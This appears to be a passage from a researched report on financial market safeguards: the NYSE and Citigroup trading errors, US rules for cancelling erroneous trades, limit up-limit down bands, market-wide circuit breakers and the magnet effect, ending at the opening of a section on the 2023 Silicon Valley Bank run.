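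The SEC first charged a breach of Regulation SCI in 2018, as part of a $14 million settlement with NYSE and two affiliated exchanges (*NYSE to Pay $14 Million Penalty for Multiple Violations*, 2018). A more recent case resembles Knight's. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), NYSE staff mistakenly left a backup trading system running on the night of 23 January 2023. An automatic check on the backup failed, but staff marked it as resolved without fully investigating. The backup's stray messages caused the main system to treat the opening auctions for 2,824 stocks as already done and skip them.

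NYSE announced at 9:48 a.m. that its systems were operating normally. Its staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09, 39 minutes after the open. The SEC faulted the exchange for having no written procedure to check that auctions had taken place. In March 2026, NYSE agreed to pay $9 million without admitting or denying the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026). Regulation SCI had existed for eight years by the time of the failure, but it had not led NYSE to monitor the auctions, which are among the most basic events of its trading day.

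### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

A failure at Citigroup's London brokerage on 2 May 2022 is a better test of pre-trade controls, because the firm had them and many worked. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traces the error through the firm's systems almost minute by minute.

A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. Another field on the screen showed the basket's value and should have revealed the mistake. But a price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

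Citigroup's pre-trade controls were hard blocks, which stopped an order, and soft blocks, which displayed a warning that the trader could override. At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without reading the whole list, and clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

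| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the trading algorithm | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed at 9:07 that a risk screen showed the wrong position, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. By then an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%, and Citigroup eventually lost $48 million. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. Its stand-ins phoned other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling, although their own monitoring system had received 284 alerts about the orders. A second monitoring team raised the matter by email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the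 trader cancelled the orders.

Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, partly because of its automatic controls. The loss was also smaller because the algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day and had sold only a small part of what it could have by the time the trader intervened. The measures that relied on someone reading a warning had almost no effect.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that one in London would have stopped every order. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within four days of the error and added a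 basket limit of $4 billion within 11 days, though that limit would still let through an order almost 70 times as large as the one the trader intended.

The case is better evidence about pre-trade controls in general than about the Market Access Rule, because Citigroup's London firm was under British rules. It also doesn't show how often such controls succeed, because orders that a broker's software blocks never reach the market, and those successes rarely become public.

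British regulators fined Citigroup on 17 May 2024, two years after the error. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million. Together the fines exceeded Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was a small fraction of the amount Knight lost.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also shows that from 2018 the PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup its trading controls were poor. The firm's own auditors had found weaknesses too. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its internal reviewers identified in those years and kept the PRA informed, but the London desk still had no basket limit in May 2022. The PRA had ample time to act over those four years, but its feedback did not secure this limit, the one control that would have prevented the error.

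### Recent cases under the Market Access Rule

Exchanges still bring cases under the American rule. Cboe, an exchange operator, lists a settlement with UBS Securities from August 2026. Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000 for inadequate controls from November 2021 to April 2026, partly at a firm that TD had absorbed. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that the firm had set one of its volume limits too high to be effective.

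Its price limit was too loose as well. For shares above $50, the firm blocked orders only if they were more than 5% away from the market price, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous execution was 3%, so the firm's software could let through orders that the exchange would consider obvious mistakes. The firm also had no adequate system for recording and reviewing its traders' overrides of soft blocks until July 2025, three years after Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once.

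## Cancelling trades after a market fault

When a mistaken order gets past a broker's controls, the exchange can sometimes cancel the resulting trade. US stock exchanges do this under their clearly erroneous execution rules, and aim to decide within about an hour. That is very fast for after-the-fact review, but by then other traders may have bought, sold and hedged in response to the mistaken trade. The exchanges decided which Flash Crash trades to cancel only after the crash was over. They have since set the thresholds for cancelling trades in advance, and they now let most daytime trades stand.

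### How an exchange cancels a trade

An exchange can cancel a share trade before settlement without having to recover anything from either side, because the trade is still only an agreement. Settlement, when the shares and the money change hands, comes one day after the trade date, according to Mondaq's *NYSE And Nasdaq Move To 23-Hour Trading Day* (2026).

Only a member firm of the exchange can request a review, so an investor must go through a broker. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) gives the deadline as 30 minutes after the trade. An officer of the exchange then decides. Under standards the SEC (2009) announced, a review should generally begin within 30 minutes of the trade and end within another 30. The officer may also act without a request, normally within 30 minutes of detecting the error, or by the start of the next day's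 trading in extraordinary circumstances. A firm that disagrees can usually appeal to a panel, unless the exchange makes its ruling final at once because so many trades are involved.

The officer compares the price of the trade with a reference price, normally the last sale on any exchange just before it. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange in the same group as NYSE, defended this choice in a Federal Register filing (2022). An average over the previous five minutes would match the method used to set the market's automatic price limits, but calculating it could make the review too slow.

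Until October 2022, a trade in a single stock during regular hours could qualify for cancellation if its price differed from the reference price by at least:

- 10% for stocks priced at $25 or less
- 5% for stocks above $25 and up to $50
- 3% for stocks above $50

These thresholds dated from October 2009, when the exchanges first adopted a consistent standard. Before then, some exchanges used fixed thresholds and others relied more on their officials' judgement, so whether a trade was cancelled could depend on where it took place.

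### Choosing 60% after the crash

The 2009 thresholds were minimums, so an exchange could set a higher threshold but could not cancel trades below them. On 6 May 2010, seven months after the rules took effect, the exchanges chose a 60% threshold once the Flash Crash was over. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities.

Someone who sold a $40 stock for $16 that afternoon got the shares back, while someone who sold it for $16.50 lost almost 59% of its value and had no remedy. Any threshold separates nearly identical trades in this way, but on 6 May nobody could know what the threshold was while trading. BATS later told the SEC that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement of which trades would be void. The SEC's order on the subsequent reforms, in the Federal Register (2010), cites reports that the lack of clear guidelines added to the confusion that day.

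In June, an error of uncertain origin led several brokerages to credit their customers with ten times the correct number of preferred shares in US Bancorp, a bank. The shares traded at around $80 for three days, when they should have been worth about $800. By the time NYSE halted trading, it had missed the deadline for cancelling at least some of the trades. On 23 July it announced that all the trades would stand.

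Four days later it reversed itself by filing an interpretation with the SEC. The interpretation treated the three days of trading as a single event and let an officer cancel all the trades at any time before trading resumed. The shares were still halted, so the deadline had not passed. This was probably the fairer result for people who had sold $800 shares for $80. But it came about six weeks after the trades, and firms that relied on the first announcement had wrongly treated the matter as settled for four days. The exchanges wrote a similar exception into their rules in 2014.

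### Thresholds fixed in advance

The exchanges proposed new rules in June 2010, and the SEC approved them on 10 September. The rules relied partly on a circuit breaker introduced that summer, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause could not take effect at every trading venue at the same instant, so a few trades might still execute at worse prices. For these trades, the rules used the price that had triggered the pause as the reference price and removed the exchanges' power to choose a higher threshold for cancellation.

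Suppose a $40 stock falls quickly and the halt triggers at $36. The reference price is now $36, which puts the stock in the 5% band. Five per cent of $36 is $1.80, so a sale qualifies for cancellation at $34.20 or less. Three sales take place before the pause reaches every venue:

| Sale price | Distance below $36 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $35.50 | 1.4% | Stands |
| $34.50 | 4.2% | Stands |
| $33.90 | 5.8% | Cancelled |

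Other thresholds applied to stocks without an active halt. If a disruption produced potentially erroneous trades in five to 19 stocks within five minutes, the exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% from the reference price. With 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. For the same $40 stock, the different rules gave these results:

| Rule | Reference price | Threshold | A sale qualifies at or below |
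|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 minimum, one stock | $40 | 5% | $38.00 |
| The exchanges' choice on 6 May 2010 | $40 | 60% | $16.00 |
| 2010 rule, after a halt | $36 | 5% | $34.20 |
| 2010 rule, five to 19 stocks | $40 | 10% | $36.00 |
| 2010 rule, 20 or more stocks | $40 | 30% | $28.00 |

SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, complained that measuring from the halt price roughly doubled the range in which bad trades would stand. It suggested a margin of 2% or five cents, whichever was greater. The SEC replied that the pause itself should prevent most such trades. It considered cancellation an extreme step and said an exchange should cancel a trade only when the price was so far off that the traders should have suspected a mistake.

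Exchanges applied the rule for large disruptions after Knight Capital's failure in August 2012. Knight's router had traded in 154 stocks, so the threshold was 30%, and the exchanges cancelled trades in only a few of them. Prices moved by more than 10% in at least 37 of the stocks, so a 10% threshold would probably have covered many more trades and reduced Knight's loss. It would also have taken shares back from many more people who had traded with Knight in good faith.

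### What a cancellation leaves behind

When an exchange cancels a trade, later trades that relied on it still stand. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $33.90 in the example above and sells them at $36 when trading resumes, for a profit of $2,100. The exchange then cancels the purchase, but the sale stands because its price was normal. The trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning them. If the price has returned to $40, replacing them costs $4,000 more than the sale brought in.

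Cancelling one side of a hedge causes the same trouble. A trader who buys shares and sells index futures against them is protected from a general fall in the market. If the stock exchange cancels the purchase, the trader still holds the futures position and would lose money in a general rise.

Four firms that commented on the 2010 rules, including Knight and its future owner Getco, wanted the exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand. The trader in the example would then have paid more for the shares but would still have owned them, so the later sale would have caused no trouble. But a buyer might have to pay more than the limit they had set. The SEC did not adopt the idea in its order.

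### Whether the fear of cancellation drives buyers away

Getco argued that cancelling trades harms more than the traders whose deals are cancelled. In a volatile market, firms that don't know which of their trades will survive may stop trading until they find out, or hedge positions they may not have. This uncertainty could reduce the number of buyers in a crash, when they are already scarcest.

The trader above stands to gain $2.10 a share if the purchase survives and to lose $4 a share if the exchange cancels it. If q is the chance of cancellation, the purchase is worth making only when

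2.10 × (1 − q) > 4 × q

which means when q is below about 34%. A buyer who thinks the exchange is more likely than that to cancel should stay out, even though the shares look very cheap.

Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, gave the standard reply to this objection when the SEC (2010) announced the proposals. She said that clear standards provide "certainty in advance as to which trades will be broken". In the example, a buyer who knows the threshold can bid $34.21 without fear of cancellation. Knowing the threshold also discourages bids at $34.20 or below, but sellers may be better off if buyers compete just above it.

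The 2010 rules provided only part of that certainty. During a crash, a trader could not know whether the disruption would cover four stocks or 40, and therefore which threshold would apply. In the largest events, the exchanges still chose the reference price and the period under review. The investment firm BlackRock and another commenter doubted that the process would be less arbitrary while the exchanges kept that choice. BATS answered that it needed some discretion for cases where the last sale was a poor reference price. A rule probably can't remove this discretion entirely, because in a long crash the last sale may be one of the bad prices.

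Traders may also try to game fixed lines. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned that a trader might deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more stock to push an event into the 30% category. For a $40 stock without a halt, that would lower the cancellation line from $36 to $28. The SEC promised to watch for manipulation during the trial period and to pursue it.

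Most of the evidence that certainty about trades standing keeps buyers in the market is testimony from firms with money at stake. In Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016), Reggie Browne of the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald said that clearer rules let him trade in "the stormiest of markets" without fearing that exchanges would cancel his trades. Bryan Harkins of BATS noted that trading was halted 1,529 times on 24 August 2015, before the exchanges clarified their rules, but only 68 times the day after the Brexit vote in June 2016. The comparison is weak, because different news moved the market on the two days and a count of halts doesn't show why buyers stayed or left. The argument is still plausible, since it assumes only that traders dislike a risk they can't estimate.

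### Who should pay for a mistake

A firm that can cancel its mistaken trades has less reason to prevent them. In June 2010 Nasdaq settled with 20 firms over weak safeguards against erroneous orders and frivolous requests for review, and fined each $10,000. Those cases were based on guidance that firms should not use cancellation as a substitute for running their systems properly.

A threshold makes the firm bear its smaller errors, somewhat like the excess on an insurance policy. But a driver still pays the excess after a serious accident, while a firm pays nothing on a trade that crosses the cancellation line. In the example, a firm that mistakenly sells at $34.30 loses $1.70 a share compared with the halt price, but if it sells at $34.10 it gets the shares back, so the larger error costs it less.

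Wellington Management, an investment firm, told the SEC that exchanges should cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances and should concentrate on blocking erroneous ones. Blocking is better where it's feasible, because it leaves no hedges or resales to unwind. But people can lose from a bad price without having made a mistake. Many of the sellers on 6 May 2010 had placed ordinary stop orders and could not have foreseen that the best available price would be one cent.

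The 2010 rules partly separated the two groups. They limited the special provision for system malfunctions to faults in the exchange's own systems, so a broker could not invoke it for a fault in its own software. Exchanges have also used the cancellation thresholds to set preventive limits. Rule text that the SEC published describes one exchange's "trading collar", which uses the thresholds to help set the prices at which the exchange will refuse to execute an order.

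### The rules since October 2022

In 2013 the exchanges introduced price bands, which set limits around a stock's recent price. Trades should not take place outside these limits. For nine years an exchange could still cancel a trade inside the bands if its price was far enough from the last sale. Commenters had objected to this overlap before the bands began, and in 2016 a subcommittee of an SEC advisory committee recommended ending it. The exchanges did so on 1 October 2022 and made the 2010 reforms permanent at the same time.

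During regular hours, trades inside the bands now stand, with few exceptions. TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from the Texas Stock Exchange, gives the current list, which the other US stock exchanges share. An exchange may still review a trade if:

- the security is exempt from the price bands, or no bands were available at the time
- a fault at the exchange let the trade through outside the bands
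- the trade took place after the stock's main exchange had halted it
- the bands rested on a wrong reference price, because of a new listing, a corporate change such as a share split, or a reopening without an auction

The last exception covers cases in which the software correctly calculates price bands from a bad reference price. NYSE Arca's filing gives the example of a $20 stock that hits its upper limit of $22, which pauses trading. The buyer cancels the order during the pause, so there is nothing to match in a reopening auction. The only quotes left are an offer to buy at $10 and an offer to sell at $90. The system takes the midpoint, $50, as the new reference price and sets bands that permit trades between $45 and $55, more than double the stock's earlier price. An officer can then substitute $22 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

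NYSE has still needed to cancel trades since the change. The opening price normally supplies the first reference price for the bands, so when NYSE skipped thousands of opening auctions on 24 January 2023, the stocks began trading without that reference. NYSE later cancelled some of the trades. On 3 June 2024 a fault in the publication of price bands let shares in Berkshire Hathaway trade at a tiny fraction of their value, and NYSE cancelled those trades too. In both cases part of the preventive system had failed, which is a good reason to keep a way of reversing trades even when prevention usually works.

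The 2022 change also addresses much of the argument about incentives. Most of the remaining exceptions concern missing bands, wrong reference prices and faults at exchanges. A broker whose program repeated Knight's failure today would have to honour nearly every trade inside the bands, including some that it could have had cancelled under the old thresholds.

### Trading through the night

Several exchanges plan to trade from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time, starting on 6 December 2026. The daytime price bands don't operate at those hours, so the exchanges proposed temporary ones. The SEC approved them in August in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The lower limit will generally be 20% below the day's closing price or the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower. The upper limit will be 20% above the higher of the two. If both prices were $40, the stock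 could trade between $32 and $48.

Reaching a limit will not pause trading automatically. The LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) explains that the exchanges expect too few overnight traders for a proper reopening auction. The stock's main exchange may instead halt trading in it for the rest of the night. The exchanges expect to replace these bands in late 2027 with ones that move with the market.

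Exchanges will depend more on cancelling trades at night than by day. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours* (2026), a summary of the exchange's filing, reports that overnight trades can be reviewed on the same basis as those in the early morning and evening sessions. Nasdaq also plans to rely on its cancellation rules at night, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026).

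This partly restores the overlap that the exchanges removed from daytime trading. The 2010 rules doubled the thresholds for single stocks outside regular hours, so the threshold for a $40 stock was 10%. If that threshold applies overnight, a sale of the stock at $35 would be within the price bands but could still be cancelled. The exchanges have a reason to accept this, since a fixed 20% band gives weak protection in a thin market. But overnight buyers will again have to consider whether a purchase at a low price will be cancelled. If the usual deadline also applies, a broker whose program malfunctions at 2 a.m. will have until 2:30 to notice and request a review.

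## Automatic trading halts

A trading halt prevents further damage, whereas cancelling trades repairs damage already done. US stock markets have two kinds of automatic halt. One stops trading in every stock when the market has fallen too far since the previous day's close. The other blocks trades in a single stock when its price moves too fast. Both are circuit breakers that trigger automatically, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether to use them.

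### The market-wide halt

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, and US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers the following year. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from six trading and investment firms, traces how the triggers have changed since.

The first version stopped trading for an hour after the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400, which were then falls of about 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but on 27 October that year the Dow reached the first trigger at 2:36 p.m. when it was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day. SEC staff noted that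 the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had been running out. Many in the industry thought the triggers were too close together and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling after the first halt.

In 1998 the exchanges switched to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, and stopped applying the first trigger after 2:30 p.m., which is why only a 20% fall could have halted the market during the Flash Crash. The exchanges adopted the present triggers in 2012:

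| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, today's triggers are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. A central data processor calculates these levels each morning and, from 9:30, receives a new index value every second. When the index reaches a trigger, the processor sends a message, and the main exchange for each stock halts trading in that stock. After 15 minutes the main exchanges reopen their stocks with auctions, and other venues wait for the results. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so trading can't stop a second time until the index is down 13%.

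### A moving price band for each stock

The second mechanism is the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan, which replaced the single-stock pauses that the exchanges had introduced in June 2010. According to Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, the plan took effect on 8 April 2013 for the largest stocks and busiest funds and began to cover the rest that August.

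The bands follow this formula:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The LULD Plan's website gives the percentage as 5% for large stocks and some exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most others, if the price is above $3. The bands move only when the new average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%. For a large stock that starts at $40, they might change like this:

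| What happens | Reference price | Price band |
|---|---|---|
| Trading is steady | $40.00 | $38.00 to $42.00 |
| The five-minute average falls to $39.70, a change of 0.75% | $40.00 | $38.00 to $42.00 |
| The average falls to $39.40, a change of 1.5% | $39.40 | $37.43 to $41.37 |
| The stock pauses and reopens at $36 | $36.00 | $34.20 to $37.80 |

Suppose the lower band is $37.43 and the cheapest offer to sell drops to that price, but nobody will pay it. Buyers can still bid less, but the exchanges mark those bids as unexecutable. The stock is in a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $37.43, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the main exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes, which it can extend by another five, and then reopens it with an auction.

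The bands limit how fast a stock can fall, but not its total loss. A stock falling 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The 1% rule can widen that gap by up to one percentage point, which is still within the 5% band. The stock could therefore lose 18% in 20 minutes without a pause. The market-wide halt, by contrast, depends on the market's total fall since the previous close, regardless of speed.

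Moise and Flaherty, economists at the SEC, found that most limit states ended within the 15 seconds. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier bands, so many pauses probably interrupted a brief shortage of orders rather than a reaction to news. Pauses were rarer in large stocks than under the 2010 rules but more common in smaller ones. The number of cancelled trades did not fall, though this is a rough measure because the data included trades cancelled for any reason. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large price swings that quickly reversed were less frequent than before the exchanges had any single-stock halts. They also found some evidence of an improvement on the 2010 version.

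### More than a thousand pauses on 24 August 2015

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a collection of assets, often the stocks in an index, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrage keeps the price of those shares close to the value of the fund's holdings, much as it ties index futures to the underlying stocks. This arbitrage becomes risky when some of the holdings aren't trading.

On Monday, 24 August 2015, US stocks opened sharply lower after falls abroad. SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, opened down 5.2%, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that more than 1,000 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly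 ETFs.

*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) compares 926 ETFs, 231 of which paused that day. The quarter of funds whose trading volume had jumped most were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest jumps. Funds that had lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the fewest. The best predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. The quarter that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. Investors who want to cut their exposure to the whole market quickly tend to sell funds that follow the index closely.

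This makes the pauses partly a result of the selling. They also spread the disruption, because a market maker can't compare a fund with its holdings, or use one to hedge the other, when either has stopped trading. SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD* that a fund can trade far from the value of what it owns if the underlying market becomes disorderly or market makers step away. Slow openings at NYSE, which had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, had the same effect. But slow openings can't be the whole explanation, since a fund that tracks Nasdaq's largest stocks was also extremely volatile, and Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically at 9:30.

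The late openings also probably prevented a market-wide halt, which is triggered by falls in the S&P 500. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's findings, explains that the official index calculation used prices only from each stock's main exchange. For NYSE stocks that had not opened there, it used Friday's close. The official index therefore fell by only 5.2%, while SPY's holdings fell by 8% based on actual trading prices. S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that calculates the index, later switched to prices from all venues.

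### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide halt first took effect during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it stopped trading four times in ten days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

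The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The exchanges promptly stopped trading in all of the more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Volatility fell after the reopening auctions to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring. But the Working Group was assessing its own members' rules, and nobody knows how the market would have behaved without a halt. Trading is usually most volatile at the open, so prices might have settled anyway on the three mornings when the halt came early.

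Independent evidence is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period (a difference-in-differences method). It found that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed and that the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But the halts also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest, which is roughly what a halt should do if its purpose is to bring in buyers.

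The halts did not address the reason for the selling. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates almost to zero on Sunday, 15 March, but the market triggered a halt one second after opening the next morning, before most S&P 500 stocks had had an opening auction. On 17 March, after the Fed announced a lending facility for short-term debt markets, the index rose by 6%, but it fell again the next day. The four halts gave investors one hour in total, enough to raise cash or rethink an order but not to learn how bad the pandemic would be. The finance professor Hui Chen, quoted by MIT Sloan, asked whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock".

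### China's circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide trading halt at the start of 2016 and dropped it from 8 January. It had two levels. The first paused trading, and the second, a fall of 7%, closed the market for the day. The market hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January. That day, trading resumed at 9:57 a.m. and the market hit the second level three minutes later, about half an hour after it had opened.

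*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. It adds that individual investors dominate trading in China, so the results may not apply to markets dominated by large institutions. But a similar sequence occurred in the US in October 1997, when a first halt was followed by a rapid fall and an early close. US exchanges then moved their triggers further apart.

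### The magnet effect

Many observers blamed the failure in China on the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a threshold closes the market and so push the price towards that threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave an early formal account in 1994. In his model, traders who expect a halt place their orders earlier because they might not be able to trade later. This makes the price more variable and the halt more likely.

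*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by modelling the whole market with and without a halt. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares can normally limit losses by selling as the price falls. This is impossible during a halt, so borrowers must sell shares to reduce their debts before one begins. Other investors will buy those shares only at a lower price, and everyone knows this in advance. As the market nears the threshold, prices become much more volatile and trading surges.

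Greater volatility alone makes a halt more likely. Suppose an index is 1% above its trigger, with no tendency to rise or fall. A standard approximation for the chance that it touches the trigger before the close is

P = 2 × N(−d / s)

where d is the distance to the trigger, s is the standard deviation of the index's movement over the rest of the day, and N gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With s at 1%, the chance is about 32%. If fear of the halt doubles s to 2%, the chance rises to about 62%, although nothing has changed in the companies whose shares make up the index.

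Chen and colleagues conclude that a halt does harm when investors are mainly trading to share risk but can help when they are mainly speculating irrationally, according to a fuller abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023).

Testing for the magnet effect is difficult because halts happen only on days of heavy selling. A price may fall faster near a threshold because of the threshold itself or because of the bad news that brought it there. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy saw such an acceleration in March 2020, which fits the magnet effect but can't establish it. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model's predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew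 sixfold when the market index came within 3% of its own circuit breaker. The study covered only a small group of stocks, and stocks rising during a collapse are unlikely to have been typical.

The Working Group found no sign of the magnet effect at the 7% and 13% levels. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by just over 6% and recovered before reaching the 7% trigger. On the four days with halts, it kept falling after trading resumed, which the group took as evidence that the threshold had not determined where prices settled. This is relevant because a rush to sell before a halt should leave fewer sellers afterward. But the magnet effect mainly concerns the approach to the threshold, and there was little time to observe it on three of the four days, when the index reached the threshold less than six minutes after the open, including one second after the open on 16 March.

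Better evidence comes from the pattern of orders before a halt. Researchers at WFE, the stock exchanges' global trade body, used detailed trading records from March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. WFE has an interest in a favourable result, but Dong, Chen and colleagues reached a similar one in *The magnet effect of price limits* (2025), which studied nine halts in six countries that month. In most of the nine, trading volume fell and the market became steadier as it neared the threshold. They also built a simulated market of individual traders that reproduced these patterns, and concluded that changes in traders' behaviour and in market conditions affect how strongly the threshold pulls prices towards it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that even in China, price limits on individual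 stocks had a calming effect.

The magnet effect probably depends on how long trading stops. A trader who misses the last chance to sell before a 15-minute halt loses little, but one who misses it before an early close has to hold the shares overnight. In the clearest suspected cases, in 1997 and 2016, a second threshold close to the first ended trading for the day. The studies of March 2020 mostly concern short halts. The S&P 500 has not come close to the 20% trigger since the exchanges adopted it, and the Working Group declined to say whether traders would rush to sell as that level approached.

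### What a halt needs to work

A halt gives people time to check whether bad news is true, cancel mistaken orders and find money. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the traditional argument that brokers can use the time to contact clients for new instructions or more margin, the cash that secures a loan or a futures position. Slower buyers can also enter the market before fast sellers have used up every offer to buy. But people who need to sell at once can't. The same paper points out that several countries with strict circuit breakers, including France and Switzerland, had some of the largest losses in the 1987 crash.

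Prices also convey information, which a halt cuts off. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) examines markets that match orders only in periodic auctions. No trades take place between auctions, so traders have no new prices to learn from. This delay matters most in thinly traded stocks, about which information is already scarce. Trading pauses should therefore do the most harm in these stocks, which also pause most often under the LULD Plan. But the study also finds that collecting orders for an auction can keep a market going when traders are too afraid of better-informed rivals to trade continuously, which is a good reason to end a halt with an auction.

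An automatic halt also needs a trigger that a computer can measure correctly during a crash, when the data are likely to be least reliable. The index did not meet this requirement in August 2015, when it was stale. In 2021 the Working Group still considered the index a single point of failure because no independent organisation calculated a backup, although S&P Dow Jones Indices said it intended to arrange one. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a theoretical model that a trigger based on volatility instead of a price level weakens the magnet effect, because traders have no fixed price to race towards.

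The halt must also cover every venue, which requires one authority or common rules. US stock exchanges share such rules, but the futures exchange CME does not receive the stock market's halt messages. In March 2020 its staff joined a conference call with the stock exchanges and stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The delay was tolerable because other traders were also slowing down, but it would have been far too long in the Flash Crash.

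Traders also need to know how the market will reopen. After August 2015, the exchanges agreed on a more uniform way to restart a stock after a pause. Some also extended the reopening auction if the stock would otherwise reopen too far from its last traded price. In March 2020, funds that reopened under this safeguard were less likely to pause again in the next half hour than funds on Nasdaq, which did not yet have it. In October 2020, CME began reopening its stock index futures five minutes before the stock market reopens from a 15-minute halt, so investors can see a price for the whole market before they bid for individual stocks.

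## The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in California, was the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States and served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. It lost about a quarter of its deposits on Thursday, 9 March 2023, and state officials closed it the next morning. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025) reports that SVB's failure set off runs on 21 other banks, two of which, Signature Bank and First Republic, also failed. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading in a falling market, but no such mechanism paused the withdrawals from SVB.

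### Why a solvent bank can fail

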